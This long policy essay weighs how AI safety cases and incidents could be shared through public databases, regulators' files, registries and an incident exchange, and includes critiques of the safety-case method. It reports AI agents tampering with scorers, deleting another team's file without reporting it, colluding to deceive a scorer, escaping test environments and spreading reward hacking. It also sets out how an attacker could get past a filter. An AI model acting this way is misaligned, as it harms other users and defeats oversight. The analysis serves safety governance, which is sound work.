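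Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the method. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Tampering with the scorer counts as cheating, and so does crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file of 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan tested twenty models, including these:

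| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

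No single developer's report could have shown a range this wide. Results also vary a lot within companies. Google DeepMind's worst model cheated almost eight times as often as its best, so a customer can infer little about a model's risk from the company's name. This variation is a reason to keep a separate record for each system.

Small differences between models are less informative. Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. The ranking also changes with the test. Some of Google's newest models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

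The worst score for prompt injection, 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, shows how easily a number can be misreported. Faisal writes that attacks succeeded in 94.3% of 15 attempts, which is arithmetically impossible. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives it as the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. If the attacks were independent, each one would succeed only about one time in six.

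Results from different testers are even harder to combine. Figures from AISI and NIST, the US standards agency, are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's. In a July 2026 study, AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or broke an explicit rule. It used an AI monitor to find the cases and called its results lower bounds. NIST similarly warns that its figures show what its tool detected in old transcripts and are not absolute claims about any model's behaviour.

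Gray Swan publishes its results under a licence that allows reuse, but keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that this is wise, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the scenarios are fair. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes the opposite approach and releases every environment and transcript. It plants detectable loopholes in coding tasks so that software can identify cheating automatically. Using both kinds of test would make it easier to notice if either was misleading. Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

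### From a cheating rate to a safety case

Even a perfectly measured cheating rate does not show that a particular use is safe. Suppose Heron cheats in 0.8% of runs, and a company gives it 10,000 tasks a month. If Heron behaves as it did in the test, it will cheat about 80 times a month. That may be acceptable if Heron drafts code that somebody checks carefully. It would be much worse if Heron managed shared storage and each cheat deleted another team's files. A model with a far higher rate could be safe enough in a job where people reliably caught the cheating before it did harm. The developer has to argue that the rate is acceptable for the particular use, and that argument has to include a threshold.

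The rate may also change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

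Something similar may have contributed to a real incident in July 2026. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer of a cybersecurity test. A low rate for Heron alone would therefore be poor evidence for a record in which hundreds of copies of Heron share their work.

### If only careful developers contribute

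A developer's willingness to publish is a poor guide to how its models behave, so a voluntary database could include worrying models even if only companies that take safety seriously contributed. Google DeepMind published its tests for scheming, but one of its models has the worst cheating rate in Gray Swan's results. OpenAI has the best rate, but it has not published a completed safety case. A voluntary database might still leave out the models that worry readers most. The published arguments about real models come from only two developers, which gives this concern some support.

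The operator of a database could also open a record for every major model, whether or not its developer cooperates. Gray Swan runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result, so outsiders could fill in part of the evidence field. The record for Grok 4.7 would show a cheating rate of 50.9% beside an empty space for the developer's argument. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that the company's tracker might inspire a "race to the top" in safety. The tracker has been public for less than a week, so it is too early to know whether it will.

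Outsiders can test only the models and safeguards they can access. They could not have examined the research model that gained limited internet access inside OpenAI, or the containment that failed to stop it. If a company uses a model only internally, the public might not even know that the database has no record of it. A public database also has to omit details that would help attackers.

Still, a database would be useful even if some developers did not contribute. Records from OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have been enough to trace the flaws in SWE-bench Verified across competitors. Careful developers also make mistakes that others could check for in their own systems. Anthropic, for example, connected a supposedly isolated test to the open internet.

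The operator would have to avoid punishing developers for reporting defeaters honestly. Heron's record has four open defeaters. If Plover's has none because nobody looked for any, a newspaper that counted defeaters would rank Plover as safer, and Heron's developer would learn to list fewer. Each record should therefore state who searched for defeaters and how long they spent. Outsiders should also be able to add defeaters to any record, so that a developer could not get a clean record by failing to look.

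## The case for confidential files held by regulators

Heron's public record leaves out the test tasks because they would help attackers. Heron is not very capable at hacking, so the rest of the record is fairly harmless. The developer of a model that could do serious damage would have to leave out much more, and people who favour confidential files think the remainder would be too vague to check. They want developers to give regulators the complete safety case and the public a summary.

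### One claim before and after redaction

Suppose Heron 2.0 is a good hacker, and its developer relies on a filter that blocks dangerous requests. One claim in its safety case might look like this in a regulator's file and in a public database (all details are invented):

| Part of the record | Regulator's version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The filter blocks at least 95% of requests for help in attacking water-treatment controls | The filter blocks the great majority of harmful requests |
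| Evidence | It blocked 1,152 of 1,200 test requests (96%) | Internal testing supports the claim |
| Known weakness | It blocked only 60 of the 100 requests written in one style, which the file describes | Some kinds of request are harder to detect |
| Second safeguard | Staff review an account after three blocked requests in a day | Staff monitor accounts for suspicious activity |

The regulator's version shows a serious flaw. The filter missed 40% of the requests in the weak style but only 8 of the other 1,100, or less than 1%. An attacker who had read the file could write every request in the weak style and stop each day after the second blocked one. If each request has the same independent chance of success, the attacker would get about 1.3 answers a day without triggering a review, so an attack that needs ninety answers would take about ten weeks. An attacker who knew the review rule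 but not the weak style would need about seventeen years.

Publishing the full version would therefore make Heron 2.0 more dangerous and undermine the claim the evidence supports. A reviewer at the regulator with the full version could raise the weak style as a defeater and ask the developer to fix it. Nobody could do that from the public version, because it would still be true if the filter caught none of the requests in the weak style.

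Competitors might also use the full file to copy the filter's design. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list this risk among developers' reasons for not reporting, along with reputational damage, legal liability and the fear that rivals will not report. They add that a legal duty to disclose test results might lead some developers to test less rigorously.

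Some of the redactions in the table are harder to defend. The 96% average would hardly help an attacker, and by leaving it out the developer mainly avoids awkward questions. A database could limit such redactions by making developers redact item by item. The public argument graph would keep an empty box for each withheld piece of evidence, with the reason for withholding it, so outsiders could see how much of the argument depended on evidence they were not allowed to read.

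### Reporting to trusted recipients

Kolt and colleagues propose sorting information by who needs it. Developers would give governments details of how they build and deploy their models, such as training data, computing resources and upcoming training runs. They would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. In the paper's cybersecurity examples, only governments learn where a developer's data centres are, but competitors may learn that a model can write malware.

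A competitor would receive this information only if it contributed its own. This rule gives developers a reason to join, but Wren, the imaginary firm with twelve employees, might have little to contribute and would miss the warnings. A careless developer that refused to take part would miss them too, although its customers might need the warnings most.

The categories also overlap. A new method of training a model to follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, and Kolt and colleagues leave open who should see it. Heron 2.0's filter raises the same problem. Its developer might be willing to tell Plover's developer about the weak style, which may affect Plover too, but not how it trained the filter.

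Governments could apply similar limits internally. A developer might show a dangerous biological result to a biosecurity agency but no other part of government. Kolt and colleagues want any agency that receives such reports to be able to protect, understand and act on them while remaining impartial. They say governments still have to build this combination.

### National registries

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler kind of file. Developers would have to enter each qualifying frontier model in a national register before releasing it to the public, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used in training, the security measures, the test results and the monitoring after release. Governments would run the register directly and keep it "pragmatically confidential and secure".

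Other industries have similar registers. Chemical suppliers in the EU must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and the US nuclear regulator keeps a national register of products that contain nuclear material. McKernon and colleagues propose fining AI developers a percentage of their turnover for failing to register. They also propose requiring businesses that use a frontier model to verify that it is registered, which would make unregistered models hard to sell.

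The proposal deliberately asks for little beyond existing information and includes no licence or mandatory standard. Heron 2.0's entry could state that the filter blocked 96% of test requests without explaining why that was good enough. A register would still be useful as an index to a collection of safety cases, because regulators can't tell that a safety case is missing unless they know the model exists.

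### An exchange for incidents

On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, asked for comments on a plan for companies to share AI security incidents in confidence. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) calls the scheme the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat drafted the plan for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. They modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the whole industry can learn from them.

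According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report whenever an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls and credentials. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days.

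The duty to report would apply even if everyone believed the environment was simulated. It would therefore cover incidents like the Claude models' break-ins.

SAFE would collect accounts of failures rather than arguments for safety, but its reports could supply defeaters for many safety cases at once. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because nobody publishes the story of an agent that tested a boundary and failed to cross it. If a report showed that Plover had probed a supplier's network and found no way in, Heron's developer could check whether Heron did the same.

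SAFE was still a proposal in September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, are not members of the alliance. Unlike a regulator's file, SAFE would be controlled by an independent body, and government agencies could attend only as observers.

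| Design | What developers file | What governments see | What other developers and experts see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted recipients (Kolt and colleagues) | Details of development, risks and safeguards | Everything, though perhaps split between agencies | Risks and safeguards; developers must contribute to receive them | No new access |
| National registry (McKernon and colleagues) | Facts and test results for each model | Everything | Limited, because the registry is confidential | Limited, but business users can check that a model is registered |
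| SAFE (Linux Foundation) | Incidents and near misses | Whatever the exchange shows its observers | Warnings if affected, and shared lessons | Some preliminary reports and guidance |

### What the European Union collects

Among current rules, the EU's come closest to collecting safety cases. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced models. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by showing that they comply in another way. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter expected it to cover only 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. By August 2025, the European Commission's list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI, the developer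 of Grok, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a developer to write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model it places on the market, although one report can cover several closely related models. The report is effectively a safety case, because it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

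The evidence requirements would fill several of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in public model reports. For each relevant test, developers must explain how they scored it and elicited the model's capabilities, compare the result with human scores where they exist, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Developers must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk after safeguards, which would help readers distinguish tasks the model can't do from tasks it refuses to do.

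The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

The Code requires a developer to file its report by the time it releases a model, so the AI Office may receive the argument on the same day that customers first get access. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies the justification without delay. It must update the report when something seriously undermines the justification, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. Each update must include a version number and a list of changes. Because the duty to file begins with release, a model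 that its developer uses only internally might never have a report.

Every developer has to address the same topics, so regulators can compare the reports section by section. But they can't compare the conclusions directly, because each developer defines its own levels of risk. The Code also doesn't require a common notation or common tests.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).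 The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing.

### Three American state laws

The American laws collect much less of developers' reasoning. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law's text also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover models that the European reports might miss, but they can leave out most of the argument.

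Under SB 53's sensible redaction rule, a developer can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Applying this rule to Heron 2.0 would produce something like the public argument graph with empty boxes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

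| Rule | What it obtains | Does it obtain a safety argument? | Can regulators compare developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A report on each model, with tests and a justification | Yes | Partly: same topics, different thresholds |
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | Mostly disclosures | Incidents more easily than risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frameworks, incident reports, registration | Disclosures | Incidents more easily than frameworks |
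| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus annual audits from 2028 | Disclosures; an auditor might ask for the argument | Only if auditors use similar criteria |

A developer that operates in all these places would face several deadlines for one event. If Heron 2.0 caused a serious cybersecurity breach, its developer might have 72 hours to tell New York, five days to tell the EU and 15 days to tell California. As a member of SAFE, it would also have four business days to tell the exchange. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a similar problem with flaws that outside researchers find. Organisations ask for different information and use incompatible categories, and reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't make it faster to report it to another. Regulators could agree on one incident form without revealing more to the public.

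### Whether regulators could use the files

A confidential safety case is useful only if someone competent reads it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit with the new European powers has 36 people. The experts who led the Code's drafting had called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

The number of files is also small. Suppose twelve developers each send five reports and updates a year, and half of the unit's 36 staff read them full-time, eleven months a year. Each file would then get a little over three months of one person's time. (Only the staff count is a real figure.) That is enough to study an argument and question the developer, but probably not to repeat the main tests. If several hundred models just below the frontier also required reports, the same staff could do little more than check that the files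 had arrived. The drafters warned that the Act's threshold, which counts the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models.

Developers can also fail to tell the regulator what matters. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, which let it demand documents, but even with them it has to know what to ask for. Kolt and colleagues suggest independent auditors and legal penalties for false reporting, though whether auditors can catch a bad argument is a separate question.

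Leaks are a more direct danger, because a store of complete safety cases would list each model's weaknesses. The risk grows with the number of agencies that hold copies. If ten agencies each had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Regulators can reduce the damage by not holding everything. The Code already lets developers keep some detailed technical documents until the AI Office asks for them. Heron 2.0's developer could likewise show the weak style to inspectors on its own premises and leave only a reference in the central file. Security details are especially hard to share, even with a regulator.

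Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when a regulator has grown too close to the companies. Regulators need people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for the developers. The Code's drafters praised Britain's AISI for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such hiring improves technical competence but creates a conflict of interest. If AI Office staff accepted a weak argument about Heron 2.0, the public might never find out. The office could publish how many files it sent back and what kinds of faults it found, without revealing the faults themselves. Independent experts with access to the files, as in Kolt and colleagues' design, would be a stronger check.

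Confidentiality does not remove the legal risk of writing down doubts, because a court may still order a company to produce its documents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a disagreement over a proposed American incident database. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that reporting could lead to lawsuits and that broad requirements would produce a lot of useless information. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, which proposed the database, replied that a company could use its reports in court to show that it had acted reasonably.

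Both could be right, since a report is good evidence of care if the company then fixed the problem and good evidence for the plaintiff if everyone ignored it. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Kolt and colleagues would go further and protect developers by law from liability that arises from taking part. SAFE has no such protection, and its backers are relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing threat information.

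### What developers would learn from each other

The most serious drawback of confidential files is that developers can't learn from them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing, in which everyone contributes and benefits, from incident reporting, in which information generally flows one way, from a company to an authority. The European reports also flow one way. A public database could warn every developer that relied on Lockbox, the faulty hacking test. If the safety cases were in a regulator's files, Dunlin's developer might keep relying on Lockbox for months.

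Anonymous summaries would help only a little. With perhaps ten developers in the system, a competitor could often guess which one wrote a given summary, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tests alone might identify a developer.

A better solution is for the regulator to search the files itself. It could find every safety case that depends on Lockbox and privately notify each developer that its record relies on a test with a known fault, without revealing which other companies had used the test. It could also count how many developers make the same assumption and publish the total. The regulator might need new legal authority to use one company's file to warn another, but these searches would preserve much of the benefit of a shared database without publishing the style of request that defeats Heron 2.0's filter.

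To do this, the regulator would need files that identify tests and assumptions in the same way. Staff could read ten reports with different layouts and make the connections by hand, but they would have to repeat this after every update.

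## The case against a common form for safety arguments

A public database and a regulator's private archive would both be easier to search if developers wrote their safety arguments in a common form. Some safety engineers object that a system's safety depends on its setting, so an argument borrowed from another system proves little. Some AI safety researchers instead doubt that developers can write strong safety cases for the most capable models, and think that people who set out to argue for safety will look less hard for danger.

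### An argument in the wrong setting

Wren, the imaginary firm that adapts an open-weight model for water engineers, could fill in the cyber template and show that its assistant has little ability to hack. But the assistant is most likely to hurt someone by misreading a pressure gauge and telling an engineer to close the wrong valve. The template has no field for that hazard because its writers were thinking about hackers, so Wren could complete the whole template without addressing it.

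Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe a real system with a hazard of this kind. It used reinforcement learning to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the drugs raises blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can make the pressure dangerously high or low. The system recommended large changes in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. After the researchers retrained the system with a penalty for large changes, the figure fell to 8%. A general test of medical knowledge would probably have missed the problem, because looking for it required knowing what a sudden change of dose does to a patient.

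Habli and Hawkins's group, at the University of York, complains that research on frontier AI safety cases has considered models' capabilities almost in isolation. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen does no harm until somebody with the motive and the resources uses the explanation. The group wants a safety case to cover the whole system, and its BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has three levels:

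- At the top, the developer argues that the benefits and risks are fairly distributed, and justifies any trade-offs with other values, such as privacy.
- In the middle, it argues that the whole system stays safe inside and outside its intended conditions, counting the people who supervise it and any backup equipment.
- At the bottom, it argues about the AI model, which may be a tool trained for one purpose or a general-purpose model.

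Links between the levels let a reviewer trace a limit on drug doses from the harm to the patient down to the penalty in training.

The BIG argument is itself a common form. The York group drew it in GSN, using reusable patterns with blanks to fill in, and adapted its pattern for general-purpose models from earlier work by Clymer and others. Habli and colleagues also accept that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests, is worrying in any setting. They want developers first to rule out such behaviour with high confidence, then to assess safety once they know where the model will be used. Their objection is therefore compatible with a shared template for dangerous capabilities, as long as nobody treats the completed template as a whole safety case.

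### The critique of 2026

In a sharper critique that Habli also co-wrote, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. Researchers justify AI safety cases by pointing to the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, but that history doesn't support a method that differs from the one those industries use. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike testing is only one of many steps. AI safety cases mostly rely on tests of a finished model.

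Feakins and colleagues particularly dislike an early proposal to turn good safety arguments into hard standards. A compulsory template would bring back the fixed rules that safety cases were supposed to replace.

They also criticize the notation in the cyber template, which links the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks to evidence without an argument in between. CAE lets authors leave out an obvious argument, but the one missing here is not obvious, because a plan to watch for new attacks does not show that there will be none.

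Their own example is a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events. The first is a model having capabilities that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the developer must provide evidence of controls during development, at deployment and after release.

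The paper works through the weapons hazard in more detail:

1. The model has learned about these weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage.
2. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this method is imperfect.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
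4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

A developer who used only the cyber template would not have to record the early decisions about training data. Recording them is a real gain, but the example concerns a hypothetical system, and its evidence comes from published research by several organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Evidence that a method worked on one company's model does not show that it works on another's. Safety engineers find the same weakness in copied arguments. Feakins and colleagues still accept some reuse, and they hope to build on this work with argument patterns for language models.

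### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of reconnaissance aircraft dating from the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a defence ministry team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

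The Nimrod safety case took four years to write and cost several hundred thousand pounds. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained what went wrong. Nobody consulted the crews and mechanics at the Nimrod's base, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. It failed to deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

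Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believed that had little reason to treat the safety case as more than a form to complete.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. In many of them, the writers followed the same mechanical format, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and argued that a system was safe without asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process. Some safety cases sat in databases that front-line staff could not easily use. He had also seen GSN diagrams yards long, and warned that putting "the system is safe" at the top of a diagram can tempt writers to work backwards from the answer.

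The Nimrod case is better evidence against complacency than against templates, because a team that assumed the aircraft was safe could have written an equally bad document in its own format. But a standard format makes such a document look finished, and thousands of neat records could give readers of a database the same impression. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. The inquiry recommended keeping them short, involving the people who operate and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the defence ministry and other authorities later reviewed and rejected risk cases.

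### Confirmation bias

Even a diligent team may favour evidence for the conclusion it has been asked to reach. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe". People whose goal is to prove safety will notice the evidence that supports it and interpret unclear evidence in its favour.

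Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one safety test, and its developer runs ten independent tests. The model will pass three on average, and the chance that it passes at least one is about 97%. A developer who reported only the passes could almost always fill in the evidence field. This could happen without anyone lying, because the team might look for faults in the failed tests, find some, and never examine the passes as closely. Requiring developers to register their tests in the database before running them could reduce this problem, because readers would notice missing results.

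Leveson proposes that regulators stop certifying systems on the basis of arguments for safety, and that engineers instead examine how a system could cause harm. In Leveson's own method, they map what controls what, then look for circumstances in which each control could fail or have the wrong effect. When analysts used the method to study how an American missile defence system might launch by accident, they found so many ways that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended, so a safety case based on the reliability of each component would have missed them.

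Leveson goes too far in stating that the Nimrod inquiry blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave listed the Nimrod's safety case as one of seven factors, along with budget cuts, the aircraft's design and its history of leaks. Leveson criticised safety cases at greater length in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil platforms, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a serious concern and says that British and Australian regulators challenge offshore safety cases rigorously for that reason. He also cites a British study in which the assessment led some organisations to think about their operations so systematically for the first time.

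Supporters of safety cases have conceded part of Leveson's point. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible, but reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Like Buhl and colleagues, they consider the evidence for the method's value weak, but note that most other safety methods have the same problem. They attribute the shortage of reports about reused argument patterns mainly to how few people publish their experiences. So nobody can say with much confidence how well a common form works, even in industries that have had one for decades.

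### Risk reports instead

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that companies should publish reports containing all the significant evidence about their current and near-future catastrophic risk. These reports would cover incidents, how well the company had kept its safety commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that nobody had enough evidence to rule out. The writers would not have to estimate the overall level of risk.

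Greenblatt does not expect companies to write serious safety cases that hold up against the most worrying risks, so readers would have to rely on the underlying evidence anyway. Trying to write such a case would also put researchers in "the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". The pressure to argue this way would be worse because a company that failed to make a good case would very likely carry on regardless, and would want the document to make it look as good as possible. Experts also disagree considerably about the risks, so evidence they can interpret for themselves is more useful to them than one company's conclusion. Checking whether a company has followed its own safety policy is not enough either, because Greenblatt considers current policies extremely weak and vague.

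Joshua Clymer, the misuse safety case's lead author, also calls risk reports "a better framing in the near-term", mostly for practical reasons. Safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development more, so politicians are less likely to require them. In the nuclear industry they can run to hundreds of pages and take a long time to review, and American policymakers associate them with European regulation. Clymer thinks companies can already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, but he does not expect them to be able to give the same assurance against extinction by vastly superhuman AI for at least five years.

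Yet Clymer expects safety cases to be valuable because they make researchers think more clearly. While working on them, Clymer noticed a danger that tests might miss. A model might turn hostile so rarely that it never does so in testing, but when it later does, it could pass the argument that changed its behaviour to all its copies. As a precaution, Clymer suggests using a variety of models whose faults are unrelated.

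The main objection to risk reports is that they weaken the burden of proof. A company controls most of the evidence about its models and can avoid looking for bad news. Missing evidence is a reason to stop if the company has to make a safety case, but it can be taken as permission to continue if the company only has to report risks. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have to show that their models are safe, but predicts that an emphasis on safety cases will just produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws will not persuade anyone to take strong action.

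Who is right depends largely on whether anyone can block a release. A regulator with that power can reject a bad safety case, so the burden of proof matters. If nobody can stop the company, a frank account of the risks is probably more useful than an argument written to justify a decision it has already made.

Renaming the document may not change much. A reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that a new name would make researchers more willing to write about extreme dangers. Risk reports can also omit risks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 104-page risk report, notes that some risks are conspicuously missing and proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered".

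Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 shows that the distinction is blurred. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says that Anthropic called it a risk report because "safety case" often implies a rigour that AI safety has not reached. But Anthropic wrote it to explain why the risk was very low, and doing so did not stop the writers from finding problems. They discovered, for example, that a file permissions fault nobody had been tracking affected two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were studying.

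### Three ways to improve a common form

Template designers could require developers to list defeaters. If the Nimrod's safety case had listed each unresolved risk as an open defeater, software would have marked the top claim as unsupported, and nobody could have filed the case as complete. But the software would have depended on what the writers entered. A team convinced that the Nimrod was safe could have answered every defeater with "no such accident in thirty years".

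A database could also require written dissent, as OpenAI's guidelines for training runs do. For the Opus 4 report, a separate team at Anthropic checked the facts and wrote a critique, and METR wrote its own review after seeing a less redacted version. Both disagreed with some details or framing but accepted the conclusion. Their reviews give readers a reason to trust the report, but they could not have prevented the model's release, because Anthropic released it in May and did not finish the report until autumn. Each record should therefore show the date of the dissent next to the date of release.

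Developers could also file arguments that failed. Anthropic had planned to argue separately that its model was incapable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend it, and that it could not get away with it. Bowman says none of these arguments was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The team could not rule out rare lapses in a model's usual good behaviour, and no frontier company had all the monitoring it would need. The team instead wrote a few dozen smaller claims and combined them into a separate argument for each of the nine routes.

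A record of the abandoned plan could save another developer months. It would also help show how often an approach fails. If twenty developers tried the three-part argument and eight gave up (invented figures), a database of only finished cases would show twelve successes and no failures. However, Anthropic disclosed its failed plan after finding a replacement. A company without a replacement would be less willing to disclose its failure, especially if it wanted to release the model anyway.

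### Databases that the critics could accept

These critics' recommendations suggest what they might want from a shared database, though none of them proposes one. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, which track each hazard and the work to reduce it. Haddon-Cave wanted a single risk register to accompany each aircraft's risk case. Leveson approvingly describes an American military standard that requires developers to consider lessons from other systems. Greenblatt would include a safety case in a risk report, provided the report also included criticism of it, and would want the company to flag any redaction that hid important information about risk.

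Wren's assistant could have an entry in each kind of database (the examples are invented):

| Critic | What the database would hold | Entry for Wren's assistant |
|---|---|---|
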